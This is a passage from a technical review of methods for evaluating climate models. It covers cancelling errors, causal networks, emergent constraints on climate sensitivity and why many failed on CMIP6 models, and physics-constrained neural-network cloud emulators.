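They also found an error that the models appeared to share. On timescales longer than two years, the buoys showed the surface of the eastern Pacific changing before the deeper water. This fits the theory, in which surface warmth affects the winds and the winds then move the deeper water. None of the models reproduced this order. Four of them agreed closely, so comparing only the models would have made their simulation of this process look reliable. But 20 years include only a few El Niños, and Linz and colleagues call the observed result less certain than they would like.

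### Splitting the error in a heatwave

Researchers can also look for cancelling errors without following a chain of causes. CLEX, an Australian research centre for climate extremes, describes how Di Luca, Pitman and de Elía (2020) did this for the hottest and coldest temperatures in 65 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6. They split each extreme into four parts: the average annual cycle, the difference between day and night, the effect of passing weather systems, and unusually warm or cold seasons.

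Suppose a model makes summers 2°C too warm on average but underestimates the extra warmth from the weather systems that bring heatwaves by 2°C. Its hottest days then have the right temperature, so an ordinary score gives an error of zero. Di Luca and colleagues' "additive error" adds the sizes of the two errors regardless of their direction, which gives 4°C.

The worst models had additive errors three to four times as large as the best. Weather systems and the temperature of cold nights usually contributed most to the large errors. CMIP6 models did about 10% better than CMIP5 models on average. Their finer grids alone could not explain the whole improvement, so CLEX concludes that modellers had probably improved some of the physics.

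The method is easy to apply to many models, but each of its four parts reflects more than one mechanism. The difference between day and night, for example, depends on cloud cover, wind and soil moisture. Two errors could cancel within that part without affecting the additive error. Modellers can still use a large error in one part to decide where to look next, which they can't do with the total.

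### Networks of cause and effect

In *Causal networks for climate model evaluation and constrained projections*, Nowack, Runge and colleagues (2020) tested many connections between regions at once. Weather in one region can affect weather thousands of kilometres away, and a good model should reproduce these links. They first reduced maps of sea-level air pressure to 50 regional patterns for each season, then used an algorithm called PCMCI to find which patterns influenced which others over the following 30 days.

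A plain correlation can't show that one region influences another, since two regions may vary together only because both respond to a third. The PCMCI algorithm removes a link if the first region no longer helps to predict the second once other relevant regions are taken into account. The remaining links form a network of several hundred, each with a direction and a delay.

To compare a model's network with the observed one, Nowack and colleagues used the F1 score:

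F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's links that also exist in the observed network, and recall is the share of observed links that the model reproduces. If the model has 400 links, 255 of which are among the 450 in the observed network, precision is 64% and recall is 57%. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

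The first test was whether the networks captured something real. When 210-year simulations from 20 models were each split into three pieces, networks from the same model matched each other better than networks from different models. The method also identified models with shared ancestry, such as four based on the UK Met Office's HadGEM. Networks made from random data scored very low against all the climate models.

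Nowack and colleagues then compared the networks of 20 CMIP5 models with those of a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The networks contain no rainfall data, yet models whose networks matched the reanalysis more closely also simulated average rainfall over land more accurately. The correlation was 0.7 for all land and for North America, 0.6 for East Asia, 0.5 for Africa and South Asia, and almost zero for Australia. Leaving out five closely related models hardly changed the global result.

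The models with the best networks mostly projected a moderate change in rainfall over land by the second half of this century, between zero and an increase of 0.1 mm a day. The models that projected the largest increases or decreases tended to have worse networks. How well a model simulated past rainfall was not a useful guide to its projected change. Nowack and colleagues think such networks are a better guide to the future than a rainfall score because they are too complex for modellers to tune.

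A curve fitted to 20 models is weak evidence about the future, and the networks may miss processes that become more important, such as drying soil. Climate scientists call a relation like this an emergent constraint, and it has to hold in new models too. *Constraining uncertainty in projected precipitation over land with causal discovery* (Debeire, Bock and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 23 CMIP6 models. It gave more weight to models whose networks matched the reanalysis and differed from those of other models. This narrowed the 5–95% range of projected changes in land rainfall for 2081–2100 by 10 to 16%, depending on the emissions scenario. The narrower range is an improvement only if the weights favour the models with more accurate projections, which nobody can check yet.

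The word "causal" also needs some caution, because PCMCI assumes that the data include every relevant variable. Debeire and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption doesn't hold for a network based only on air pressure, but argue that this matters less when the aim is to score models rather than to establish each link. That is a fair defence of the score, but it also means that a missing link is weak evidence about what is wrong inside a model.

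### From a diagnosis to a repair

None of these tests changes a model. Neelin and colleagues report that going from finding a faulty relationship to giving specific advice about a formula can be a large step, even when scientists began with a clear physical hypothesis.

In dry regions, evaporation depends on how much water the soil holds, and the strength of this dependence varies among climate models. Maloney and colleagues report that where it varies most, differences in simulated rainfall explain up to half of the variation. A team that blamed the land component and rewrote its soil formulas to correct the relationship might therefore be changing the wrong part of the model.

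Neelin and colleagues suggest combining diagnostics with perturbed-physics experiments, in which scientists run a model repeatedly with different parameter values. If the faulty relationship improves when scientists change how clouds mix with the surrounding air, but not when they change how fast droplets become rain, they have a much better idea of which part of the model to work on. Neelin and colleagues also recommend including staff from modelling centres in the groups that design diagnostics, because they know what they could realistically change.

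A change that improves one aspect of a climate model's simulation can make others worse. Maloney and colleagues note that when a model better simulates slow variations in tropical rain, such as the Madden–Julian oscillation, its average climate often becomes less accurate. They suspect that such improvements happen for the wrong reasons, but a correct change could have the same effect by exposing an error elsewhere in the model. A developer who sees only the scores for tropical variability and average climate can't tell which has happened.

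The scores can also become targets. CLEX suggests that CMIP7 could admit only models with an additive error of about 5°C or less, which the best models already achieve. Such a rule would be harder to satisfy through cancelling errors than a limit on the total error. But modellers could still adjust parameters until each of the four parts looked right, and errors might then cancel within the parts. Using many diagnostics makes this harder, but it also gives modellers more conflicts between scores to resolve. The NOAA task force planned tools to help them do so.

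### What the method needs

A process diagnostic only works if we know enough physics to say what a correct relationship would look like. Theories of particular phenomena may be less secure than conservation of energy. All five of Linz and colleagues' models agreed on how the slope of the warm water layer responds to wind, but this response didn't fit either of two published versions of the recharge oscillator theory. The buoy data alone weren't enough to settle the matter, and Linz and colleagues took the mismatch as a sign that the theory might need refining. If they had judged the models by the theory, they would have failed all five, perhaps wrongly.

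Testing a process also depends on observations that are independent of the models. A reanalysis is only partly independent. Gleckler left reanalyses out of his comparison because their implied ocean heat transport had faults very similar to those of the atmosphere models. Linz and colleagues preferred sparse buoy data to more complete products for a similar reason. This is less of a problem for air pressure. Nowack and colleagues got almost the same ranking of models from a second reanalysis, though they had to discard some patterns that changed abruptly when satellite data became available in 1979.

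The model's output and the observations must also describe the same quantity. GFDL's AM4 simulated daily average temperatures fairly accurately over many land areas, but its daily highs were 1 to 4°C too low over most land and its lows were slightly too high. These errors seem to cancel in the average, though part of the discrepancy may come from how height is defined. Weather stations measure temperature two metres above the ground, while AM4 calculates it two metres above a level about two-thirds of the way up the vegetation. Over a forest, the model's figure is for air well above thermometer height, where days are cooler and nights are warmer. Measurements at two heights in New York State suggest that this explains some of the discrepancy but not all of it.

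Finally, modellers need parts that they can change separately. Scientists could trace the premature rain in CM3 and other models to the formula for how cloud droplets become raindrops, because modellers had written that formula to represent that process. They could then change the formula and rerun the model.

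## Emergent constraints and how they fared on new models

An emergent constraint uses differences between existing models, whereas changing a formula and rerunning a model shows how that one model's forecast depends on the formula. Scientists look for something they can measure today that varies from model to model in step with the size of a future change. They then measure it in the real world and work out which future change corresponds to the measured value. If this works, the observation narrows the forecast, which an ordinary skill score rarely does. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020), a review of the method, discusses its "huge promise and potential dangers".

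### Fitting a line across models

The calculation is an ordinary linear regression in which each model supplies one point. The horizontal coordinate, x, is the quantity that scientists can observe. The vertical coordinate, y, is the future change, such as climate sensitivity. Scientists fit a straight line through the points:

y = a + bx

They then put the measured value, x_obs, into the equation to get a best estimate of y. This estimate is uncertain for two reasons: the measurement has an error, σ, and the models don't lie exactly on the line but scatter around it by a typical distance, s. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, combine the two numerically, and the result is very close to this formula:

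variance of y = b²σ² + s² × [1 + 1/n + (x_obs − x̄)² ÷ Σ(x_i − x̄)²]

n is the number of models, x_i is the value of x in model i, and x̄ is the average across models. The first term is the measurement error, scaled by the slope of the line. Inside the square brackets, the 1 represents the scatter of individual models, 1/n the uncertainty in the height of the line, and the last term the uncertainty in its slope. This last term grows as the measurement moves away from the models' average, because a small error in the slope then has a larger effect.

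Take ten invented models with an average x of 1.0 and a Σ(x_i − x̄)² of 0.9. The fitted line is y = 1 + 2x, the scatter is 0.4°C, and the measured value of x is 0.9 ± 0.1. Then:

best estimate = 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8°C

variance = 2² × 0.1² + 0.4² × [1 + 0.1 + 0.1² ÷ 0.9] = 0.040 + 0.178 = 0.218

uncertainty = √0.218 ≈ 0.47°C

Without the measurement, the ten models give 3.0 ± 0.74°C. The constraint therefore lowers the estimate slightly and reduces the uncertainty by more than a third. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scatter of the models, so a better satellite would hardly help. Even a perfect measurement would reduce the uncertainty only to 0.42°C.

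The formula treats the real climate as one more model drawn from the same population. Suppose all ten models leave out a process that would add 0.5°C to the real warming. The right answer is then about 3.3°C, but the calculation still gives 2.8 ± 0.47°C, because it has no term for an error that every model shares. Sanderson and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, and it applies equally to fitting such lines across AI models. The formula also treats the models as independent, although many share code. Schlund and colleagues make the same simplification and acknowledge that it can produce spurious correlations.

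### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer century

The strongest case for the method is an early study of snow albedo feedback. Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. When snow melts, it uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms the air further. *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback* (Hall and Qu, 2006) found that the strength of this feedback differed by a factor of three among 17 models.

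Testing the feedback directly would take a century of measurements. But snow also melts every spring, when the sun rises higher and the land warms. Hall and Qu therefore calculated the same ratio twice for each model, over land north of 30°N:

ratio = change in surface albedo ÷ change in temperature

Hall and Qu calculated the seasonal ratio from the changes between April and May in the present climate. For the climate change ratio, they compared April in the twentieth century with April in the twenty-second, in simulations where greenhouse gases rise until 2100. Across models, differences in the seasonal ratio accounted for 92% of the variation in the climate change ratio (r² = 0.92), and the slope of the line was close to 1. A model's seasonal ratio therefore predicted the size of its climate change ratio, not just whether it would be higher or lower than in other models. Hall and Qu attribute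 this to snow responding so quickly to warming that it hardly matters whether the warming takes a month or a century.

They also checked that this ratio was the part of the feedback worth constraining. The feedback's strength depends on the incoming sunlight, on how much a change in the surface's reflectivity changes the planet's, and on this ratio. In most models the planet's reflectivity changed by about half as much as the surface's, with agreement to within 10%, so nearly all the disagreement about the feedback's strength came from the ratio.

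Satellites and temperature records supplied the measurement. Three models came very close to the observed range, eleven underestimated the feedback, and three overestimated it by no more than 20%. The satellite estimate is less certain than its statistical error suggests, because the reflection of all sunlight is inferred from a single visible wavelength band. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellites exaggerated the drop in albedo between April and May by a factor of two.

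Hall and Qu also identified a possible cause. In preliminary results, the strength of the feedback correlated with the albedo that modellers had prescribed for deep snow. If the snow in a model is too dark, losing it changes little about how much sunlight the surface reflects. A modelling centre can look up the prescribed albedo and correct it.

*Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo feedback* (Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) also describes the seasonal cycle as a good predictor of the long-term feedback. It cites an earlier breakdown in which 80% of the simulated feedback came from the contrast between snow-covered and bare land, and 20% from snow darkening as it warms. A model could have the right total with the wrong mixture of the two, so even this constraint can miss errors that cancel.

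### Temperature fluctuations and climate sensitivity

Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, tried to constrain the sensitivity of the whole climate rather than a single feedback such as snow albedo. They used the fluctuations around the warming trend instead of the trend itself, because models with high and low sensitivities had reproduced the trend about equally well.

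There is a physical reason to expect large, slow temperature fluctuations to go with a high climate sensitivity. A planet that loses little extra energy for each degree of warming takes a long time to return to normal after a warm year, and it also warms a lot when carbon dioxide doubles.

Cox and colleagues began with a very simple energy balance:

C × rate of temperature change = Q − λT

T is the departure from the normal temperature, Q is a disturbance to the planet's energy budget, C is the heat capacity of the climate and λ is the extra energy lost per degree of warming. If Q varies randomly from year to year, two standard results follow:

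correlation between one year's temperature and the next: α = e^(−λ/C)

variance of temperature ÷ variance of Q = 1 ÷ (2λC)

Nobody knows C very well, but combining the two equations eliminates it. Since climate sensitivity is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, F, divided by λ, the result is:

ECS = √2 × (F ÷ σ_Q) × Ψ, where Ψ = σ_T ÷ √(−ln α)

Here σ_Q and σ_T are the standard deviations of the disturbance and the temperature. If σ_T is 0.1°C and α is 0.55, for example, Ψ is 0.1 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.13°C.

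Scientists can calculate Ψ from thermometer records, but they can't measure F ÷ σ_Q, because the satellite record is too short to give a reliable σ_Q and F can't be observed in the real world. Cox and colleagues therefore used an average of this ratio from the models, where it was only weakly related to sensitivity. With that average, the theory predicted a slope of 12.2 for a graph of sensitivity against Ψ. The fitted slope across 16 CMIP5 models was 12.1.

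They divided the years from 1880 to 2016 into overlapping 55-year windows, removed the linear warming trend from the temperatures in each, and averaged Ψ over the windows. The observed value implied a sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. That range was 60% narrower than the IPCC's range at the time, which was 1.5 to 4.5°C. The new estimate put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at less than 1%.

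#### Three objections and a reply

Three groups of critics published comments later that year. The theory holds only for random disturbances, but the historical record also contains the effects of greenhouse gases, pollution and volcanic eruptions. *Climate constraint reflects forced signal* (Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis on pre-industrial control runs, in which none of these change. Ψ was still correlated with sensitivity, at 0.80, but the fitted line had shifted, so the same observed value gave a 95% range of 2.6 to 5.4°C, compared with 1.6 to 4.0°C from the historical runs. The 4.0°C upper limit came mainly from the models' response to historical forcing, not from their natural fluctuations.

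The historical record may also be too short. When Po-Chedley and colleagues took random 137-year pieces of the control runs, only about 7% showed a relationship as strong as the published one. The result also depended on which models were included. Cox and colleagues used one version from each modelling centre to stop the centres with the most runs from dominating. Adding six models they had listed but left out of the main analysis reduced r² in the historical runs from 0.59 to 0.42.

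Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues, in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*, removed the last four decades of data, when human influence was strongest. Using only 1880–1975, they estimated climate sensitivity at 3.2 ± 0.7°C. The unconstrained models gave 3.3 ± 0.7°C, so the observational constraint added almost nothing. The best estimate also varied with the length of the window. It was 3.4°C for 5 years, 2.5°C for 25 years and 2.9°C for 75 years.

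They also object to the intercept, the a in y = a + bx. According to the theory, sensitivity is proportional to Ψ, so the line should pass through zero. The observed Ψ is about 0.13°C, and multiplying it by the slope of 12.1 gives only 1.6°C. The other 1.2°C of the published estimate comes from the intercept, which isn't part of the theory. This unexplained intercept makes the close match between the two slopes much weaker evidence that the theory explains the regression, though the regression can still predict well.

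Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira (2018), in *Assumptions for emergent constraints*, compared three ways of separating natural fluctuations from the forced trend. Subtracting a straight line removes the trend only crudely, because the forcing did not grow steadily. In ten runs of one model, Po-Chedley and colleagues found that subtracting a line gave higher values of Ψ after about 1950 than subtracting the average of the runs.

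*Cox et al. reply* (2018) responded with experiments on simple climate models that had one or two heat reservoirs, and with further tests of how removing the trend affected the result. The original paper had already reported similar estimates from other temperature datasets and from all 39 available historical runs. It had also defended the 55-year window, which gave the smallest uncertainty and the slope closest to the theory.

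These answers were about the CMIP5 models, but the relationship almost disappeared in the next generation, CMIP6. When Schlund and colleagues recalculated it with all the CMIP5 models they could use, Ψ accounted for 31% of the variation in sensitivity, compared with 1% in CMIP6.

The group that proposed the constraint accepted this. In *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (2024), Williamson, Cox and colleagues asked why it works for CMIP5 but not for CMIP6. One assumption that may be wrong is that F ÷ σ_Q has little to do with a model's sensitivity. If the two are related in the newer models, the equation could still be correct for each model even if sensitivity showed no correlation with Ψ alone. A theory of one planet doesn't guarantee a correlation across 40 models, because the correlation also depends on how the models differ in other ways.

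### How easily a search finds correlations

Cox and colleagues had a theory before they drew the graph, but other constraints may have begun with a correlation that somebody noticed and then explained. Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, tested how far a search for such correlations can be trusted by carrying out a very large one.

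Researchers derived 41,741 possible predictors of climate sensitivity from 48 variables in 28 CMIP5 models. The predictors included averages, year-to-year variation and seasonal swings for different latitudes, seasons and heights. If none of them were really related to sensitivity and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 2,090 would still look significant on average.

To test whether chance could explain the strongest correlations, Caldwell and colleagues replaced the models' sensitivities with random numbers and repeated the search 1,000 times. The real data had more correlations above 0.7 than the random data usually produced, but the comparison was unfair because closely related models have similar climates and similar sensitivities, and the random numbers didn't reproduce that similarity. Caldwell and colleagues therefore removed the most closely related models until about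 24 reasonably independent ones were left. The real data still had roughly as many strong correlations as before, but with fewer models, chance alone could produce about as many. They also used a more careful method, which replaced the models with independent combinations of them. With this method, the real count was below the limit of what chance would produce, however many independent models they assumed.

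Chance could therefore explain all 41,741 relationships, though some may still be real. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a weak but real relationship would be lost among thousands of accidental ones. They also think a very strong relationship is implausible in principle, because it would mean that a single feature of today's climate controls most of global warming.

They conclude that a constraint needs a convincing physical explanation, preferably one that came before the correlation, in which case a simple significance test is enough. If the correlation came first, they recommend treating it as a hypothesis and testing it on other sets of models. One published relationship had already failed such a test, since humidity in the subtropics and monsoon regions predicted climate sensitivity well in CMIP3 but not in CMIP5.

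Physical explanations are easy to find, however. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, note that the parts of the climate are so closely connected that some real mechanism will partly explain many of the correlations that a search finds. An explanation therefore has to be tested too. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018), in *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, instead derive relationships between variability and sensitivity from simple models before looking for them in complex ones.

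In 2018 Caldwell and colleagues tested the explanations for 19 published constraints on climate sensitivity. They divided each model's sensitivity into the contributions of separate feedbacks and checked whether each constraint's correlation came from the feedback proposed to explain it. According to Schlund and colleagues' summary, only four of the 19 were credible, and the others were either implausible or impossible to test this way. The 2018 paper also tested five constraints derived from older models on the CMIP5 models, and one passed.

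### Eleven constraints and a new set of models

CMIP6 made a larger test possible. Schlund and colleagues used the same software to calculate 11 constraints on climate sensitivity, all published before the CMIP6 data, for both generations of models. Ten involved clouds, directly or indirectly, and the other was Cox and colleagues' Ψ. The table shows six of the 11. R² is the share of the variation in sensitivity that the fitted line accounts for, and the ranges cover 66% of the probability.

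| What scientists measure today | R² in CMIP5 | R² in CMIP6 | Sensitivity from CMIP5 (°C) | Sensitivity from CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much less low tropical clouds reflect when the sea is warmer | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
| Fluctuations in global temperature (Ψ) | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere | 0.41 | 0.16 | 3.42 ± 0.65 | 3.67 ± 1.06 |
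| Error in rainfall over the southeastern tropical Pacific | 0.33 | Below 0.01 | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.74 ± 0.64 | 4.21 ± 1.04 |
| Seasonal response of low subtropical clouds to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |

Averaged over all 11, the range of sensitivity widened by 51% and the best estimate rose by 12%. Eight constraints were statistically significant at the 5% level in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. Five out of 11 is far more than chance would produce, so Schlund and colleagues conclude that a few of the constraints retain some skill, though much less than the original studies suggested. For one constraint, based on errors in humidity, the slope of the line changed sign.

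Some of the old correlations were probably coincidences, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in a way that would weaken real relationships. In CMIP5, most of the disagreement about sensitivity came from low clouds over subtropical oceans, and most constraints measured something related to those clouds. In CMIP6, some models' high sensitivity comes partly from clouds over the Southern Ocean, and measurements of subtropical clouds provide little information about clouds there.

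In the invented example, if each of the ten models also has a second feedback unrelated to x, the results change. This feedback raises sensitivity by 0.5°C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7°C between models. The slope is still 2 and the measurement is still 0.9, but the scatter around the line grows from 0.4 to 0.81°C. The estimate changes from 2.8 ± 0.47°C to 3.3 ± 0.87°C, even though the original process works as before. As in most rows of the table, the new estimate is higher and less certain.

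Whether the new estimate is better depends on whether the second feedback exists in the real world, which the regression can't establish. CESM2 is a mixed case because its Southern Ocean clouds are more realistic but its limit on ice crystals is faulty. Schlund and colleagues suggest that the simpler CMIP5 models may have produced overconfident constraints because they lacked processes that matter in reality. They therefore recommend treating a constraint based on one process as a constraint on that process, not on climate sensitivity.

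#### The constraint that got better

The constraint in the last row of the table, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2015, did better on the new models than on the old ones. That looks like the successful prediction a sceptic would ask for.

The CMIP5 result, however, depended heavily on which models were included. R² was 0.38 with the 15 models from the original study that Schlund and colleagues could obtain, but fell to 0.05 when they added 11 others.

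The CMIP6 result is also fragile. In the per-model data from Schlund and colleagues, six of the 26 models lose more than 2% of their low cloud for each degree the sea warms, and all six have sensitivities of at least 4.7°C. Three are versions of CESM2, and two more, HadGEM3-GC31-LL and UKESM1-0-LL, use the UK Met Office's atmosphere model. Without these six, R² falls from 0.62 to about 0.1. Removing the most extreme points weakens almost any correlation, so this doesn't refute the constraint. But the correlation depends largely on two groups of related models, one of which had a known fault in its clouds.

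### Why constraints from observed warming have lasted better

*Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?* (Lutsko, 2020) distinguishes constraints based on clouds from those based on temperature. Temperature-based constraints rule out models whose historical simulations don't match the observed warming.

Schlund and colleagues explain why constraints based on past warming might be more robust. Global warming to date reflects the sum of all the feedbacks, so if modellers add a cloud process that amplifies warming, the model should both simulate more warming for recent decades and project more for the future. The model then moves along the line relating the two instead of away from it, whereas a measurement of subtropical clouds would not capture the new process.

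In 2020, Tokarska and colleagues tested an emergent constraint on the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. They used recent warming trends as the observable and got similar results from CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. Almost none of the cloud-based constraints gave similar results across the two.

Models can match past warming through errors that cancel, but recent warming trends are less prone to this than the whole record. Aerosol cooling changed little after the 1970s, so it hides less of a model's excessive response to greenhouse gases. Schlund and colleagues warn that estimates based on these trends still depend on assumptions about forcing and about natural variations from decade to decade, either of which could be wrong.

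How well a constraint works also depends on the quantity it targets. Watson-Parris and colleagues note that observed trends strongly constrain warming over the next few decades but leave equilibrium sensitivity very uncertain. They cite a 2026 study by Duffy and colleagues, in which targeted changes to a model substantially shifted its equilibrium sensitivity but barely changed its transient response. Two versions of a model could therefore agree on warming so far and at mid-century but disagree about the long run.

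The constraints that have held up best connect two quantities with closely related physics. Snowmelt in spring and snowmelt in a warmer century involve the same process, and Hall and Qu measured them in the same units. Recent warming and mid-century warming involve the same combination of feedbacks, over similar lengths of time. The failed constraints mostly connected a local feature, such as rainfall in one part of the Pacific, with the final warming of the whole planet. That connection depends on several other processes, and a change in how models represent any one of them can break it.

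Watson-Parris and colleagues report that the IPCC's latest full assessment applied observational constraints to its ranges for global surface temperature, ocean heat uptake and sea-level rise. Robust constraints on rainfall, winds and extreme weather are still hard to find, and scientists have not agreed on a general way to use observations of the present to narrow projections.

#### Combining constraints and tuning to them

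If no single observable captures everything, researchers can use several. In 2020, Bretherton and Caldwell combined several constraints on climate sensitivity. For CMIP3 and CMIP5 models, the combination gave a higher best estimate than the plain average of the models and a narrower range than the individual constraints. Schlund and colleagues recommend this approach because several observables can represent several processes. But if all the constraints come from models that lack the same feedback, combining them will narrow the range without correcting the resulting error.

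A constraint can also lose its value once modellers know about it. They could adjust a model until x matches the observation, but Nowack and Watson-Parris, citing a 2019 review by Hall and colleagues, warn that this doesn't guarantee a better y. In the snow example, correcting the albedo of deep snow would probably improve both x and y, because it fixes the cause of the error. But reducing a rainfall error by adjusting an unrelated setting might leave the clouds unchanged. If every centre did this, all the models would have nearly the same x while their projections still differed, so no line could be fitted through them. Hall and colleagues advised testing proposed constraints on other sets of models, especially the newest.

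### Learning the relationship inside each model

Nowack and Watson-Parris think such tests should be part of the method from the start. They see three weaknesses in existing constraints: the link between the observable and the future is indirect, one or two simple measures can hardly represent something as complex as the climate, and a long enough search will always find correlations. They borrow their remedy from machine learning, where researchers judge a relationship by how well it predicts data they did not use to find it.

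Their preferred method is controlling-factor analysis. It doesn't fit one line across many models. Instead, it finds how a quantity such as the effect of clouds on radiation depends on its surroundings within a single model or within the observations:

change in cloud effect ≈ θ₁ × change in factor 1 + θ₂ × change in factor 2 + …

Each θ is the strength of one relationship. Suppose monthly data show that the clouds in a region reflect 1 watt per square metre less sunlight for each degree of surface warming, and 2 watts more for each unit of strengthening in a layer of warm air above them. If a model projects 3 degrees of warming and half a unit of strengthening, the predicted change in reflected sunlight is −3 + 1 = −2 watts per square metre. These numbers are invented, but Ceppi and Nowack used these two factors in 2021 to constrain the global cloud feedback.

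They predicted the clouds at each point on the globe from conditions in a surrounding region 105 degrees of longitude wide and 55 degrees of latitude high. With so many inputs, an ordinary regression would fit noise, so they used ridge regression, which penalizes large values of θ. The procedure then had three steps:

1. For each climate model, they learned the θ values from simulated months in the historical period only.
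2. They gave these relationships the surface temperatures and air layers from the same model's run with quadrupled carbon dioxide, and compared the predicted cloud feedback with the one the model actually produced.
3. They learned θ values from real observations and combined them with each model's projected changes in the two factors.

The second step compared predicted with actual feedbacks, a test that emergent constraints lack. Across 52 CMIP5 and CMIP6 models, the two had a correlation of 0.87, although the relationships used for the predictions came entirely from the historical period. The third step combined four sets of observed relationships with the 52 models to produce 208 estimates of the real feedback. Ceppi and Nowack then widened the resulting range to include the prediction errors from the second step.

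A controlling-factor analysis also has far more data to learn from, with a value for every month at every location. An emergent constraint has one point per model, usually between 10 and 60 in total, so a few related models can determine the result, as the six did for Zhai's constraint. A controlling-factor analysis also needs more modest physical reasoning. Meteorologists already know that surface temperature and the air above affect low clouds, but nobody had a comparable reason to expect rainfall off South America to predict global warming.

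Nowack and Watson-Parris note that the method constrains how clouds respond to their surroundings but not how those surroundings will change, so models can still disagree about future patterns of surface temperature. They add that choosing the factors still takes judgement, and that the test in the second step can only cover processes that the models contain, because it uses simulated futures. The correlation of 0.87 therefore doesn't rule out that all 52 models leave out the same cloud process.

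A relationship can also change as the climate warms. The assumption that effects simply add up works fairly well for the global cloud feedback, but less well for water vapour in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. When carbon dioxide quadruples, this vapour barely changes in some models and more than triples in others. Nowack and other colleagues had to adapt the method in 2023 to apply it to stratospheric water vapour.

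## Learned models of weather, climate and orbits tested against known physics

Neural networks learn nearly everything from past data, so they too can rely on relationships that hold in today's climate but fail in a warmer one. Networks that simulate weather and climate are good AI systems on which to try climate science's tests, because physicists know the main laws the atmosphere follows and can recognize some wrong answers even where they have no observations.

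Most of these tests still use only the network's output. A researcher can notice that its predictions create energy from nothing without examining any activations. Such a test is more demanding than a skill score, but it doesn't show how the network reached its answer. Only a few studies have examined a network's internal processes.

### Making a network conserve energy

Some scientists train neural networks on very detailed simulations of clouds, then use the networks in place of a climate model's cloud formulas. The network receives the temperature, humidity and other properties of a column of air and predicts how clouds will heat and moisten it at 30 heights. Ordinary training doesn't require these predictions to conserve energy and water.

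Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, found that their early neural network roughly conserved energy in each atmospheric column, and that the planet's total energy didn't drift noticeably over a five-year simulation. They concluded that the network had learned an approximate physical relationship without being instructed to.

An approximate relationship may not be good enough. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, point out that the forcing from carbon dioxide is only about one watt per square metre in realistic simulations, so a leak of that size could hide it. They tried two ways of enforcing four conservation laws, which cover energy, water and two types of radiation. One adds a penalty during training:

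training loss = α × violation of the laws + (1 − α) × prediction error

A larger α puts more weight on obeying the laws and less on accuracy. The other method builds the laws into the network itself. The network predicts 214 of its 218 output values freely, and a fixed final step calculates the remaining four so that the outputs satisfy the laws.

Beucler and colleagues trained the networks on three months of data from a simulated planet covered by ocean, then tested them in the same climate and in one with the sea surface 4°C warmer. The table gives average squared errors and violations, in squared watts per square metre.

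| Network | Error, training climate | Error, 4°C warmer | Violation, training climate | Violation, 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 28 | 265 |
| No constraint | 156 | 633 | 458 | About 300,000 |
| Light penalty (α = 0.01) | 154 | 471 | 125 | About 2,000 |
| Heavy penalty (α = 0.5) | 177 | 496 | 5 | 470 |
| Laws built in | 169 | 567 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In the training climate, the unconstrained network was about as accurate as the lightly penalized one and more accurate than the others, so anyone choosing by error alone would have had little reason to add physical constraints. In the warmer climate, the light penalty reduced the error by about a quarter and the built-in laws by about a tenth.

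The violations were an earlier warning sign. The square root of 458 is about 21, so the unconstrained network typically violated physical laws by about 21 watts per square metre even in the climate it was trained on. Opposite violations in different columns can cancel out, which may be why the planet's total energy can look stable. In the warmer climate, the typical violation grew to more than 500 watts per square metre.

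A model can obey physical laws more closely than another and still be less accurate. Linear regression broke the laws less than the unconstrained network did but had the largest errors. Among the three constrained networks, the one that broke the laws most was the most accurate in the warmer climate. Suppose clouds should add 6 watts per square metre to a lower layer of air and 4 to an upper one. A network that predicts 9 and 1 conserves energy, because the total is still 10, but it puts the heat in the wrong place. A network that predicts 6.5 and 4.5 breaks the law by 1 watt per square metre but is much closer to the correct value in both layers.

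In a later paper, *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues trained on 42 million examples and brought the error of the version with built-in constraints to within 3% of the unconstrained network's. They also toned down the earlier optimism, writing in the 2021 revision that obeying conservation laws doesn't guarantee good results far outside the training data, for example in the tropics of a warmer climate. The first paper's results agree with that, since even its best network had three times as much error in the warmer climate as in the familiar one.

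These results bear on the disagreement over whether to build physics into models or check for it afterwards. Kelp and colleagues, who prefer checking, note that constraints have not consistently improved the accuracy or stability of small networks either. Constraints did help Beucler's networks, but the most helpful penalty was a weak one.

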